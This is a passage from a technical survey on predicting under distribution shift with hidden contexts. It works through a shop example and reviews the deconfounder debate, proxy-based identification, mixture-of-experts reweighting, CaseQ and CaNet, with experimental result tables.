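If a fraction s of the customers with purchase x come in summer, their T-shirt rate is 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.6s, so every prediction for the shop amounts to a guess about s. The ordinary predictor uses s = 0.9 for ice-cream buyers and 0.1 for other customers, and the interventional predictor uses 0.5 for both. A predictor's excess error is 0.36 times the mean squared error in its value of s.

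The table compares the two predictors in the training shop and in three new environments. The first new environment is the reversed-seasons shop, where the summer and winter ice-cream rates are swapped. In the second, half the customers buy ice cream in each season. In the third, the ice-cream rates are the same as in training, but only 10% of customers come in summer.

| Environment | True T-shirt rate, ice-cream buyers | True T-shirt rate, other customers | Excess error, ordinary | Excess error, interventional |
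|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.058 |
| Link reversed | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.230 | 0.058 |
| Input and context independent | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.058 | 0 |
| Link intact, summer share 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 0.070 |

When the link is reversed, the ordinary predictor is off by 0.48 on both rates and the interventional predictor by 0.24, so their squared errors are 0.230 and 0.058. When input and context are independent, the ordinary predictor is off by 0.24 and the interventional predictor is exactly right.

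The interventional predictor does worse in the last environment because adjustment discards the evidence that the input still gives about the context. Only 18% of customers there buy ice cream, and half of those come in summer, so the interventional prediction of 0.6 is correct for them. Of the other 82%, only about 1% come in summer, but the interventional predictor still treats them as an even mix of summer and winter customers and predicts 0.4, when the true rate is 0.11. The ordinary predictor treats a customer without ice cream as probably a winter customer and predicts 0.16.

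The outdated mix of seasons also contributes to the error. With the new P(C), the backdoor formula gives 0.36 and 0.16, and the excess error falls from 0.070 to 0.013. With these numbers, the ordinary predictor, which uses the evidence in the purchase but assumes the old mix, has the same excess error. Combining that evidence with the new mix would eliminate the excess error.

Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They inserted markers naming a review site into reviews, so that the marker matched the label about 90% of the time in training. Their method, Causal Fine-Tuning, approximates P(Y|do(X)). When the match stayed at 90%, the method's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 90.6, slightly below the 91.4 of ordinary fine-tuning. It scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning when the match fell to 70% (80.3 against 78.1) and to 10% (49.2 against 37.8). The gain was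 largest where the match changed most, but 49.2 is about what guessing would achieve on two equally common labels.

### Estimating an effect and predicting a label

In the training shop, 0.6 and 0.4 are the correct values of P(Y|do(X)), the target of a causal estimate. They are worse forecasts than 0.84 and 0.16 for customers who decide for themselves, because a forecast is accurate if it is close to P(Y|X) in the environment where someone uses it.

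*A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* (Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria, 2019) describes a medical case in which confusing the two would be dangerous. A model trained on hospitalized pneumonia patients learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The hospital tended to send asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, so the association was a sound basis for predicting deaths under that policy. But the model was intended for deciding whom to admit, and its prediction of low risk was wrong for patients not yet admitted.

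Good prediction across environments does not require finding causes. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that searches for the direct causes of the label. When all training environments are identical, the earlier method selects no inputs, because it needs variation between environments to identify causes. Their method selects every input, which predicts better if the next environment is also the same.

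*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) treats robustness and causality as separate goals. It bounds the worst-case error of a linear predictor over a class of new environments defined by the differences between two training environments. The bound doesn't require a causal model. The predictor's coefficients approach causal effects only under additional invariance conditions.

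### Objections and replies

The premise that P(Y|X, C) never changes can fail. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of patients becoming resistant to a drug, which changes the effect of a given dose. Neither predictor accounts for this change. If we count resistance as part of the context C, P(Y|X, C) is stable again, but P(C) has changed. Defining C more broadly therefore makes a fixed P(Y|X, C) easier to defend than before, but a fixed P(C) harder.

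Barboza and colleagues also give an example in which P(Y|do(X)) changes with P(C). Severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If severe cases become more common, only the effect at each level of severity, P(Y|do(X), C), stays the same. The interventional target then lacks the invariance that motivated it. The best reply is that some context mixes are naturally stable. For example, the mix of seasons over a full year is stable if trade is steady. In other cases, an analyst may be able to estimate the new mix and reweight the contexts.

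The premise about the link also assumes that the input influences the label rather than the reverse. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* discusses models that estimate a person's age from chemical marks on DNA. Age changes the marks, but changing the marks would not change how much time has passed since birth. P(Y|do(X)) therefore equals P(Y), which is the same for every input and useless for prediction. Mao and colleagues avoid this problem for photographs by defining the label as an annotator's judgement, which the image does influence. Their solution does not work when the label is a disease that produced the features of an X-ray.

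Complete ignorance of the new link is rarely realistic, because unlabelled inputs from the new environment can contain clues. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a label with one recorded cause, A, and one hidden cause, C, where a recorded variable X acts as a proxy for C:

Y = C + A + ε_Y

X = C − A + ε_X

All four variables on the right are independent with variance 1. The best predictor based on A alone has an expected squared error of 2. Adding X lowers this to 1.5, although X has no effect on Y. If a new environment adds noise of variance v to X, the error of the predictor that uses X rises to 1.5 + v/4, which is worse than using A alone once v exceeds 2. But the noise also raises the variance of X from 3 to 3 + v, which an analyst can detect without labels. Zuo and Wang's method learns from several training environments to recognize from such signs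 when a proxy is no longer reliable, and then drops it.

A defender of the interventional target can reply that different shifts sometimes look the same in the unlabelled inputs. Zuo and Wang prove that no summary of those inputs is sufficient when two such shifts require different predictors. The shop is a simple example, since half the customers buy ice cream both in the training environment and when the link is reversed.

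A few new labelled examples can settle such cases. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) analyses the choice among candidate linear predictors fitted to plentiful old data. The number of new labelled examples needed to choose reliably is inversely proportional to the gap between the candidates' errors. Large shifts tend to create large gaps, so causal knowledge is most useful when the environment has changed a lot. When the gap is too small for the available sample, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate.

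A different objection is that intervening on an image or a text is ill-defined. Yu and colleagues concede that do(x) may be ill-posed for raw text. Overwriting a review would change a reader's impression but not the reviewer's satisfaction, so the effect depends on which of these the label records. Removing the grass from a photograph is also ambiguous unless we specify what replaces the grass.

The best reply is to treat the intervention as a mathematical device. Christiansen and colleagues require their causal model only to reproduce the training and test distributions, so its interventions need not be ones that anyone could carry out. Yu and colleagues define do(x) as setting several numerical representations computed from the text, and describe their causal diagram as a scaffold rather than a literal account of how language arises. This makes the target well defined, but its value for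 prediction depends entirely on the assumptions about how environments differ. Positivity is also doubtful for images, since a clear photograph of a cow in a pasture could not have been taken at sea.

### Which shift favours which target

Suppose that the shop's two seasons remain equally common and only the association between season and ice cream changes. The interventional predictor then has the lower error exactly when the summer ice-cream rate minus the winter rate is below 0.4, half the training difference of 0.8. The ordinary predictor is therefore still better after a context-link shift that slightly weakens the association, but not after one that removes or reverses it.

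When the mix of contexts shifts but the link stays intact, the ordinary predictor does better. Its expected squared error is 0.058 lower for every possible mix of seasons, including that of a shop open only in winter. A large enough shift can still make both predictors poor, and the remedy then is to update P(C) and keep using the input as evidence about the context.

When the new link is uncertain, the same threshold of 0.4 applies to its average. A manager who considers positive and negative differences equally likely should choose the interventional predictor, and one who expects the difference to stay near 0.8 should choose the ordinary predictor. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a related result for a linear model in which the label's effect on an extra input varies randomly between environments. If that effect averages zero, a predictor that ignores the extra input has an average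 error no higher than one fitted to the pooled data using all the inputs. Otherwise, their guarantee holds only when the effect varies enough between environments.

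## What data can reveal about a hidden context

Both the interventional predictor and any update to the mix of seasons depend on the hidden season, so we need to know how much we can learn about it from the sales records.

A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the observed data and the stated assumptions together determine its value. Wang (2020) explains in *Multiple Causal Inference with Bayesian Factor Models* that no algorithm can accurately estimate a quantity that is not identifiable, even from infinite data.

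### Different shops with the same records

In each of the three shops below, half the customers come in summer, and 90% of summer customers and 10% of winter customers buy ice cream. The shops differ only in what leads people to buy T-shirts.

| Quantity | Original shop | Only ice cream matters | Only the season matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt rate, summer, ice cream | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.925 |
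| T-shirt rate, summer, no ice cream | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.925 |
| T-shirt rate, winter, ice cream | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.075 |
| T-shirt rate, winter, no ice cream | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.075 |
| P(Y=1\|X=1) and P(Y=1\|X=0) | 0.84 and 0.16 | 0.84 and 0.16 | 0.84 and 0.16 |
| P(Y=1\|do(X=1)) and P(Y=1\|do(X=0)) | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.84 and 0.16 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

As an earlier example showed, effects of 0.2 and 0.68 can produce the same sales records. The third shop shows that an effect of zero can produce them too.

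The records do limit what the effect of ice cream on T-shirt purchases could be. Of all customers, 42% bought both products. If the shop handed everyone an ice cream, these customers would still buy a T-shirt, but the records don't show how the half who bought no ice cream would respond. P(Y=1|do(X=1)) therefore lies between 0.42 and 0.92. By the same reasoning, P(Y=1|do(X=0)) lies between 0.08 and 0.58, so the effect is between −0.16 and 0.84. These limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. More data makes the endpoints more precise but does not bring them closer together.

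The same ambiguity arises in a neural network that represents the context with a latent variable. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding* (Chen, Ruan and Zhang, 2026) demonstrated this on coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, where a hidden binary variable influenced both the digit and the background colour. By construction, setting the digit to 0 gives a blue background with probability 0.40, and setting it to 1 gives one with probability 0.60. An existing neural causal model estimated these probabilities as 0.58 and 0.62. Its estimates varied by only about 0.02 across random starts, although the first was too high by 0.18, so agreement between training runs was not evidence that this estimate was right.

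Chen and colleagues then trained their own model, which has a discrete latent context and a training weight that rewards uncertainty about the context of each image. Changing this weight moved the first estimate between 0.49 and 0.72 and the second between 0.54 and 0.83, all within the Manski bounds. The Euclidean distance between the learned and true distributions of the context was 0.19, 0.37 and 0.57 at weights of 1, 10 and 100. The model with the largest distance also fitted the joint distribution of digit and colour best, so a good fit did not indicate an accurate context. Chen and colleagues designed the method to produce a range of candidate answers and do not claim to recover the true context.

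In 2021, Rissanen and Marttinen reported a related problem with the causal effect variational autoencoder, an earlier network that infers a latent confounder. It estimated the true effect correctly in simple cases, but not when its latent variable was misspecified or the data distribution was complex. The same caution applies to CaseQ (the model of Yang and colleagues) and CaNet (a method for graph data), which infer contexts from data that don't record them.

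### The deconfounder

Several inputs recorded together might reveal a hidden context that one input cannot. *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (Wang and Blei, 2018) developed this idea into a method called the deconfounder. In its example, a film producer wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a hidden context, because action films employ certain actors and also tend to earn more than comedies. But the cast list contains information about genre, since actors who work in the same genre tend to appear together.

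The deconfounder has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the casts. This is a model with a latent variable for each film, such that the actors' appearances are independent of one another given that variable.
2. Estimate the latent variable for each film from its cast.
3. Adjust for the estimate as if it were a recorded confounder.

An analyst can check the first step by hiding part of each cast and testing how well the factor model predicts it. The third step is argued by contradiction. If the latent variable did not capture a confounder that influenced several actors' appearances, those appearances would still be associated given the latent variable, and the factor model would not fit. A confounder that influences only one actor's appearances creates no such association, so Wang and Blei have to assume that the data include all confounders of this kind.

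D'Amour (2019), in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, showed with two counterexamples that this is not enough. In the first, all relations are linear:

X_j = α_j C + noise, for each input j

Y = β₁X₁ + … + β_mX_m + γC + noise

The correlations among the inputs determine the coefficients α_j only up to scale. If we double every α_j and halve the standard deviation of C, these correlations stay the same. With γ unchanged, the covariance that C creates between each input and the label falls by half, but different effects β_j can compensate. In a numerical example, the effects compatible with the data ranged from values with the opposite sign to values nearly twice the true effects. Adding more inputs need not narrow this range relative to the size of the effects.

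The second counterexample removes the ambiguity of scale by making the context and at least three inputs binary. The inputs then determine both P(C) and P(X|C), but not how the label depends on the context.

Suppose the shop's manager learns from a market survey that half the customers come in summer, and that 90% of summer customers and 10% of winter customers buy ice cream. The manager then knows that 90% of ice-cream buyers come in summer and that 84% of ice-cream buyers also buy a T-shirt, but the share who do both could be anything from 74% to 84%. If it is 74%, every winter buyer of ice cream also buys a T-shirt, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.91. If it is 84%, none of them does, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) is 0.47. Knowing the share of customers in each season and their ice-cream rates therefore barely narrows the original range of 0.42 to 0.92.

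Many inputs together can reveal the context almost perfectly, but D'Amour proves that positivity then fails. Suppose the shop sells five seasonal products, each bought at the same seasonal rates as ice cream and independently of the others within a season. A customer who buys all five almost certainly comes in summer, because only one winter customer in 100,000 does so. The backdoor formula for handing out all five products still gives winter half the weight, but the records contain almost no winter customers who bought all five, and the T-shirt rate has to be estimated from them.

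These two cases lead to a general theorem. Unless the analyst restricts how the label may depend on the inputs and the context, P(Y|do(X)) either equals P(Y|X) or is not identifiable, even if the joint distribution of the context and the inputs is known. D'Amour also fitted a model with six inputs to 15,000 simulated examples. A weak penalty that would normally be harmless could move the estimate anywhere in the range compatible with the data.

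Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen went further in a comment, calling the deconfounder's premise incorrect. Wang and Blei (2019) rejected this in their reply, which has the same main title as their original paper, *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*. They said their theorems require the substitute confounder to be a deterministic function of the inputs. They agreed that the hidden confounder is then effectively observed, and said the method relies on this. They also advised against using the deconfounder when the inputs influence one another, as in a time series.

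Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, responded with specific cases, including one in which the two inputs are already independent. An unrelated coin toss then counts as a variable that makes them independent, although adjusting for it removes no confounding. Wang and Blei (2020), in *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder*, answered that the result of the coin toss cannot be worked out from the inputs. Their answer to a second counterexample relied partly on a refined version of the assumption about single-input confounders, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the example satisfied the original paper's version. In an update, Ogburn and colleagues accepted that the new assumptions are enough to control for confounding, but objected that these assumptions create new problems for the original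 theorems.

One of these problems is that a pinpointed substitute violates positivity. Wang and Blei concede this and accept that their theorems therefore need further technical assumptions. One theorem assumes that the inputs and the substitute contribute separately to the outcome, that the inputs' contribution varies smoothly, and that the substitute is constant within regions of the input space. Any change in the outcome within a region must then come from the inputs. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, warn that restrictions on the outcome may severely limit where the method applies. The dispute therefore leaves D'Amour's theorem intact. Many inputs can reveal a context, but learning its influence on the label from them also requires an assumption that the data cannot fully test.

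### Proxies, environments and concept variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that is a noisy measurement of the hidden context. Suppose the cashier notes whether each customer wears sandals, as 80% do in summer and 20% in winter, and that within a season sandals are unrelated to both purchases. Of the 420 customers in every 1,000 who buy both ice cream and a T-shirt, 327 wear sandals. If n of the 420 come in summer, then

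0.8n + 0.2(420 − n) = 327

and n = 405, the correct number. Repeating this for the other three combinations of purchases recovers the full seasonal table, and with it the interventional predictor.

This calculation requires the proxy's error rates. If the manager wrongly believed that 90% of summer customers and 10% of winter customers wear sandals, the same equation would give n = 356. The other combinations would also give plausible numbers, and P(Y=1|do(X=1)) would be 0.76 instead of 0.6. Both sets of error rates fit the records perfectly, so a single proxy of unknown accuracy does not identify the effect.

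A second proxy can settle the question. Suppose the cashier also notes whether customers wear sunglasses, which are as informative as sandals and unrelated to them within a season. The two proxies then agree for 68% of customers, whereas they would agree for 82% if each were 90% accurate. In 2014, Kuroki and Pearl studied how to recover effects from such noisy measurements, and Miao and co-workers later gave general conditions for doing so with two proxies. In D'Amour's summary of these conditions, one proxy must be independent of the inputs and the other independent of the label, both given the context. When D'Amour added two proxies to the simulation with six inputs, the weak penalty no longer determined the answer, although the estimates still varied considerably between runs.

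Some inputs may serve as proxies. *Multiple Causes* (2019), a later paper on the deconfounder, uses some causes as proxies to identify the effects of others. This requires knowing that certain inputs have no effect of their own on the label. In the shop, sunscreen sales might meet this condition, but beach towel sales might not if the towels hang beside the T-shirts.

Data from several environments can also help reveal the hidden context. If hospitals differ only in their mix of patients, the hospital a patient attends is a noisy proxy for that context. LaCIM, a neural network designed to separate the causes of the label from other latent factors, also relies on several labelled environments. A concept variable, meaning a recorded variable that carries the dependence between input and label, can help too. A radiologist's list of findings would qualify if the diagnosis depended on the X-ray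 only through those findings.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a concept variable together with a proxy to adapt a predictor to a new mix of contexts. In 2024, Tsai and colleagues showed that their method, ProxyDA, can use several labelled environments instead of the concept variable. Both methods need unlabelled data from the new environment during training, including proxy values.

### One proxy and a mixture of experts

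*Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires less data. It needs either one proxy S for the hidden context or several training environments, only one of which must have labels. It does not need the proxy in the new environment. The method assumes that the context C is discrete and that only its distribution P(C) changes between training and use, which is context-mix shift. It estimates P(Y|X) in the new environment, not P(Y|do(X)).

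They make three main assumptions about the proxy and the inputs:

- **Independence.** The proxy is unrelated to the input and the label once the context is fixed.
- **Rank.** The matrix M, whose rows are the distributions P(S|C=c), has full rank. No row is then a weighted sum of the others, and the proxy must have at least as many values as there are contexts.
- **Weak overlap.** For each context c, some input x makes that context likely, with P(C=c|X=x) ≥ η for some η above one half.

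The third assumption is nearly the opposite of positivity, despite its name, because it requires some inputs to reveal the context. In the shop, η is 0.9 because ice cream indicates summer with probability 0.9 and its absence indicates winter with the same probability.

The identifiability proof begins with the equation

P(S|x) = Σ_c P(S|c) P(c|x)

The left side is observable, and the number of independent directions in which it varies with x gives the number of contexts. Suppose that two different models both reproduce it. The rank assumption implies that a single matrix A converts one model's P(C|x) into the other's for every x. Weak overlap then restricts A. Where one model is nearly certain of the context, a large positive or negative entry in A would produce a probability above 1 or below 0 in the other. As η approaches 1, A must approach a matrix that merely renames the contexts. After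 such renaming, the two models' values of P(c|x) differ by at most an amount of order

(1 − η)/(2η − 1)

This expression is 2 at η = 0.6, which is useless as a bound because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. It falls to 0.125 at η = 0.9 and about 0.01 at η = 0.99. Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 as the number of input features grows, provided that each feature adds some information about the context. For the five seasonal products, η is 0.99998.

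Training has two stages. In the first, an encoder (a neural network) converts the input into a probability for each context, and a decoder, the matrix M, converts these probabilities into a prediction of the proxy. Many combinations of encoder and decoder may predict the proxy equally well, so the loss includes a penalty on the largest variance in any row of M to select among them. This penalty favours less extreme proxy distributions, and it provably favours the true M when η is exactly 1. The number of contexts is increased until the prediction of the proxy on held-out data stops improving.

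When η is lower, the penalty can select the wrong model, as it does in the shop example. There, 74% of ice-cream buyers and 26% of other customers wear sandals. The true model reproduces these figures with sandal rates of 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter, and a 0.9 probability of summer for ice-cream buyers. A second model fits equally well with rates of 0.74 and 0.26, by treating everyone who buys ice cream as a summer customer and everyone else as a winter customer. The penalty selects the second model. Because that model assigns each customer to a season with certainty, its predictions remain 0.84 and 0.16 when the mix of seasons changes. With all five products as inputs, the two models would be almost indistinguishable.

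In the second stage, a mixture of experts predicts the label. There is one expert for each context, and the encoder's probabilities weight their outputs:

P(Y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) P(Y|x, c)

The experts share all network layers except the last, so that an expert for a rare context does not have to learn everything from a few examples.

This stage has the same problem as D'Amour's second counterexample. In the shop, experts that predict 0.9 in summer and 0.3 in winter for ice-cream buyers fit the training data, because their weighted average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Two experts that both predict 0.84 fit equally well. The theorem of Prashant and colleagues establishes P(C|X), which alone does not determine P(Y|X, C) for inputs that leave the context uncertain. The sandals calculation shows that the proxy and the label together could determine it, but the second stage fits the label from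 the input alone. When the labels come from only one environment, the proxy and the label cannot be used this way. The experts must then learn from inputs that reveal the context and extrapolate to those that do not, which works only if the shared layers and simple final layers suit the problem.

### Reweighting to a new mix

Once the encoder and the experts are correct, adapting to a new mix of contexts is simple. The link P(X|C) has not changed, so Bayes' rule gives

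P_test(c|x) ∝ P_train(c|x) × P_test(c)/P_train(c)

with the results rescaled to sum to 1. The experts stay as they are.

If only 10% of the shop's customers come in summer at test time, the ratio P_test(c)/P_train(c) is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for summer and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for winter.

| Customer | Summer, before rescaling | Winter, before rescaling | New probability of summer | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
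| Buys ice cream | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Buys none | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 | 0.012 | 0.107 |

These predictions equal the true T-shirt rates in this environment, so the excess error is zero, compared with 0.013 for the ordinary predictor and 0.070 for the interventional one.

Prashant and colleagues estimate the new mix of contexts from unlabelled inputs, using the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues with the context in place of the label. Because P(X|C) is fixed, the distribution of any function of X within each context is also fixed, so a change in its overall distribution must come from the mix. If a fraction s of the shop's customers come in summer, the share who buy ice cream is 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). A share of 18% therefore implies s = 0.1.

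### Experiments

Prashant and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with three contexts, whose shares changed from 15%, 35% and 50% in training to 70%, 20% and 10% in testing. With a proxy, the method reached 89.6% accuracy, compared with 48.4% for ordinary training and 52.3% for the best alternative. With several environments instead of a proxy, the corresponding figures were 81.1%, 46.6% and 49.0%. Without the variance penalty, the method still reached 87.0% with a proxy and 79.4% with several environments, so the penalty accounted for little of the gain. The relation between input and label differed greatly across the simulated contexts, and a single predictor does worst under those conditions.

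They then used five prediction tasks based on US census surveys. In the first three tasks below, they hid a variable with two groups and reversed the groups' shares from 95% and 5% in training to 5% and 95% in testing. In the other two, the training data came mostly from California and the test data mostly from Puerto Rico. The table gives test accuracy.

| Task | Hidden context | Ordinary training | Best other baseline | Prashant and colleagues |
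|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | disability | 0.670 | 0.702 (VREx) | 0.709 |
| Public health insurance | age | 0.776 | 0.780 (IRM) | 0.809 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | state | 0.552 | 0.562 (IRM) | 0.658 |
| Income | state | 0.805 | 0.856 (ProxyDA) | 0.883 |
| Same address a year ago | state | 0.755 | 0.751 (IRM) | 0.758 |

IRM and VREx penalize predictors whose behaviour differs between environments. The other baselines were Group-DRO, which minimizes the highest loss among the groups, and DANN and DeepCORAL, which make the features of training and test inputs similar. The method had the highest accuracy in every task, but its lead on the last task was smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.008).

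IRM, VREx and Group-DRO had the advantage of receiving the true contexts in training, but still did worse. ProxyDA was at a disadvantage because it needs both a proxy and several environments, and Prashant and colleagues replaced whichever was missing with random noise. They also limited it to 5,000 training examples because of its memory use. The comparison therefore shows that ProxyDA is unsuitable when either the proxy or the environments are missing, but not how it performs with both. None of the baselines reweighted its predictions to a new mix of contexts, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of inferring the context well from that of adapting to the test data at all.

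The conditions were also favourable, because the test sets were constructed by changing the mix of a known variable, and two of the three proxies were artificial copies of the context with 80% or 95% accuracy. The real proxies, for disability in the employment task, were public insurance coverage and independent living. Public insurance in the United States also depends on age and income, so among people with the same disability status it is probably still related to the inputs or the label, which would violate the independence assumption. Even so, the gain over ordinary training in that task was about 4 percentage points.

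### Where the method breaks down

Reweighting cannot make up for a context missing from the training data. If the shop had opened only in summer, there would be no winter expert, and the ratio P_test(c)/P_train(c) would divide by zero for winter. Prashant and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every context in the new environment also occurs in training. A context that is rare in training satisfies this assumption, but its expert can still have little data to learn from. In the public-insurance task, only about 210 of the 4,205 training examples came from the group that made up 95% of the test set.

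Weak proxies magnify sampling error. With sandal rates of 0.8 and 0.2, ten extra sandal wearers among the 420 customers who bought both products would change the estimated number of summer customers by 17. With rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the same ten would change it by 100. A proxy with too few values cannot separate the contexts. A yes-or-no proxy such as sandals might distinguish summer from winter, but it cannot identify four seasons. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the context may not be discrete.

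The new mix is easy to estimate when the inputs depend strongly on the context. From 1,000 unlabelled customers, the manager could estimate a summer share of 0.1 with a standard error of about 0.015. If the ice-cream rates were 0.55 and 0.45 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the standard error would be about 0.16.

A larger sample does not help if the link between season and ice cream has also changed. Under the winter promotion described earlier, 90% of customers buy ice cream in both seasons, and half still come in summer. The summer share is therefore estimated as 1 instead of 0.5, and reweighting predicts T-shirt rates of 0.9 for ice-cream buyers and 0.7 for other customers, when the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4. Its excess error is 0.09, compared with 0.058 for the ordinary predictor. The change cannot be detected from the unlabelled purchases, because a shop with the old link and only summer customers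 would also sell ice cream to 90% of them.

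## Backdoor adjustment with inferred contexts

The mixture of experts in the previous section needs either a proxy for the hidden context or several training environments, and many data sets have neither. CaseQ, a method for sequences of events, and CaNet, a method for graphs, attempt backdoor adjustment without either by training a network to infer a context from the input alone. They aim to estimate the interventional distribution P(Y|do(X)), whereas Prashant and colleagues estimate P(Y|X) in the new environment.

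### From the backdoor sum to a training objective

The backdoor formula combines P(y|x, c), the probability of the label within each context, with P(c), the overall frequency of the context. In CaseQ, Yang and colleagues use a set of expert networks, one per context, to represent P(y|x, c). Another network, the context estimator, takes the input and outputs a probability Q(c|x) for each context. The training objective starts from the logarithm of the backdoor formula:

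log P(y|do(x)) = log Σ_c P(c) P(y|x, c)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(c|x) leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average weighted by Q:

log P(y|do(x)) = log Σ_c Q(c|x) × [P(c) P(y|x, c) / Q(c|x)]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the sum therefore gives a lower bound:

log P(y|do(x)) ≥ Σ_c Q(c|x) log P(y|x, c) − Σ_c Q(c|x) log [Q(c|x) / P(c)]

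Training adjusts the experts and the estimator to maximize the right side. The first sum is a prediction term, which is high when the experts give the observed label a high probability under the inferred contexts. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the inferred context distribution Q(c|x) from the prior P(c), which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) derives the same bound for CaNet.

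The shop example shows how tight the bound is. Suppose the shop hands a customer an ice cream and the customer then buys a T-shirt. The left side is log 0.6, or −0.511. Because the shop chose to hand out the ice cream, only the T-shirt is evidence about the season, and it makes the probability of summer 0.5 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.75. If Q gives summer a probability of 0.75, the right side is also −0.511. If Q gives it 0.9, the share of summer customers among ice-cream buyers in the sales records, the right side is −0.583. For a customer who is handed an ice cream but buys no T-shirt, the best Q gives summer a probability of 0.125. As Yang and colleagues note, the bound is exact only if Q matches the distribution of the context given both the input and the label. The estimator receives only the input, which is the same for both customers, so it cannot give them different probabilities of summer.

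### CaseQ

CaseQ takes a user's history as the input X and predicts the next event, such as the next film the user will rate, as the label Y. Yang and colleagues build CaseQ on an existing sequence model, such as a recurrent network. Each of its D layers contains K experts, called inference units, which are copies of the existing model's layer with separate parameters. A branching unit in each layer scores the inference units according to the history so far, converts the scores into probabilities, and passes on the sum of the units' outputs weighted by these probabilities.

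A context in CaseQ is a choice of one unit in each layer, so D layers of K units each can represent K^D contexts with only K × D units. For example, two layers of four units represent 16 contexts with eight units. The probability of a context is the product of the probabilities of its units. Yang and colleagues argue that sharing units across contexts helps with contexts that are rare or absent in training. For example, one layer might distinguish summer from winter and the next weekdays from weekends. A network trained without winter weekends would still have trained winter and weekend units. This helps only if the new context is a combination of parts seen in training.

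The prior P(C) is also unknown. Yang and colleagues considered a uniform prior, but they were concerned that it would constrain the estimator too much. Averaging Q over all the training sequences would be slow, and would reflect only the period the data came from. Yang and colleagues instead generate a small number of random event sequences and average Q over those. This average shows which contexts the network assigns more probability to when its input is uninformative. It changes as the network trains, so it is not an independent estimate of how common each context is.

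The main experiments tested whether CaseQ's predictions stayed accurate over time. Yang and colleagues trained on the earlier part of each user's history and tested on later events, with a gap of up to 30 events after the validation event. They used Movielens, a dataset of a million film ratings, and Yelp, a dataset of business reviews. The table gives the ranking score NDCG, which is higher when the correct item appears nearer the top of the list. The baseline is SASRec, an existing self-attention model that this version of CaseQ builds on.

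| Data | Gap in events | SASRec | CaseQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movielens | 0 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| Movielens | 30 | 0.384 | 0.429 |
| Yelp | 0 | 0.436 | 0.452 |
| Yelp | 20 | 0.402 | 0.433 |

On Movielens, widening the gap reduced SASRec's score by 15% and CaseQ's by 7%. The pattern was similar with two other base models. The scores are averages over five runs, without error bars. The test inputs included the events inside the gap, so the models had up-to-date histories and only their parameters were old. The gap is measured in events rather than days, so thirty ratings entered in one evening count the same as thirty spread over a year.

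### CaNet

CaNet predicts labels for the nodes of a graph. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the nodes are users of a social network and the label is whether a user likes basketball. In any network, having friends who love sports is good evidence that a user likes basketball. Having young friends is also associated with liking basketball in a university's network, but it may not be on LinkedIn. The hidden context is where the network formed, and the input is a user together with the surrounding part of the graph.

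A graph neural network repeatedly updates each node's representation by combining it with those of its neighbours. Each CaNet layer has K versions of this step and an estimator that turns the node's current representation into K probabilities, which weight the K outputs. One variant of CaNet extends the graph convolutional network (GCN), which weights neighbours by a fixed rule, and the other extends the graph attention network (GAT), which learns the weights.

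Each layer of CaNet infers its own context from K possibilities, with a uniform prior over them. The KL divergence from this prior is log K minus the entropy of Q, the estimator's distribution over contexts, so the penalty is largest when the estimator is certain of the context. Wu and colleagues say that the inferred contexts need not correspond to any actual context.

CaNet was tested on three citation networks with artificial spurious features and on three graphs with natural shifts. The table covers five of these data sets, with a GCN as the base model. Scores are accuracy percentages, except for Twitch, where they are areas under the ROC curve, scaled so that 50 is chance.

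| Test data | Ordinary training | Best other method | CaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, new spurious features | 74.3 | 92.8 (Mixup) | 96.1 |
| Citeseer, new spurious features | 74.9 | 77.3 (Mixup) | 94.6 |
| Arxiv, papers from 2014–2016 | 56.3 | 56.8 (SR-GNN) | 59.0 |
| Arxiv, papers from 2016–2018 | 53.5 | 54.3 (SR-GNN) | 56.9 |
| Arxiv, papers from 2018–2020 | 45.8 | 46.2 (SR-GNN) | 56.3 |
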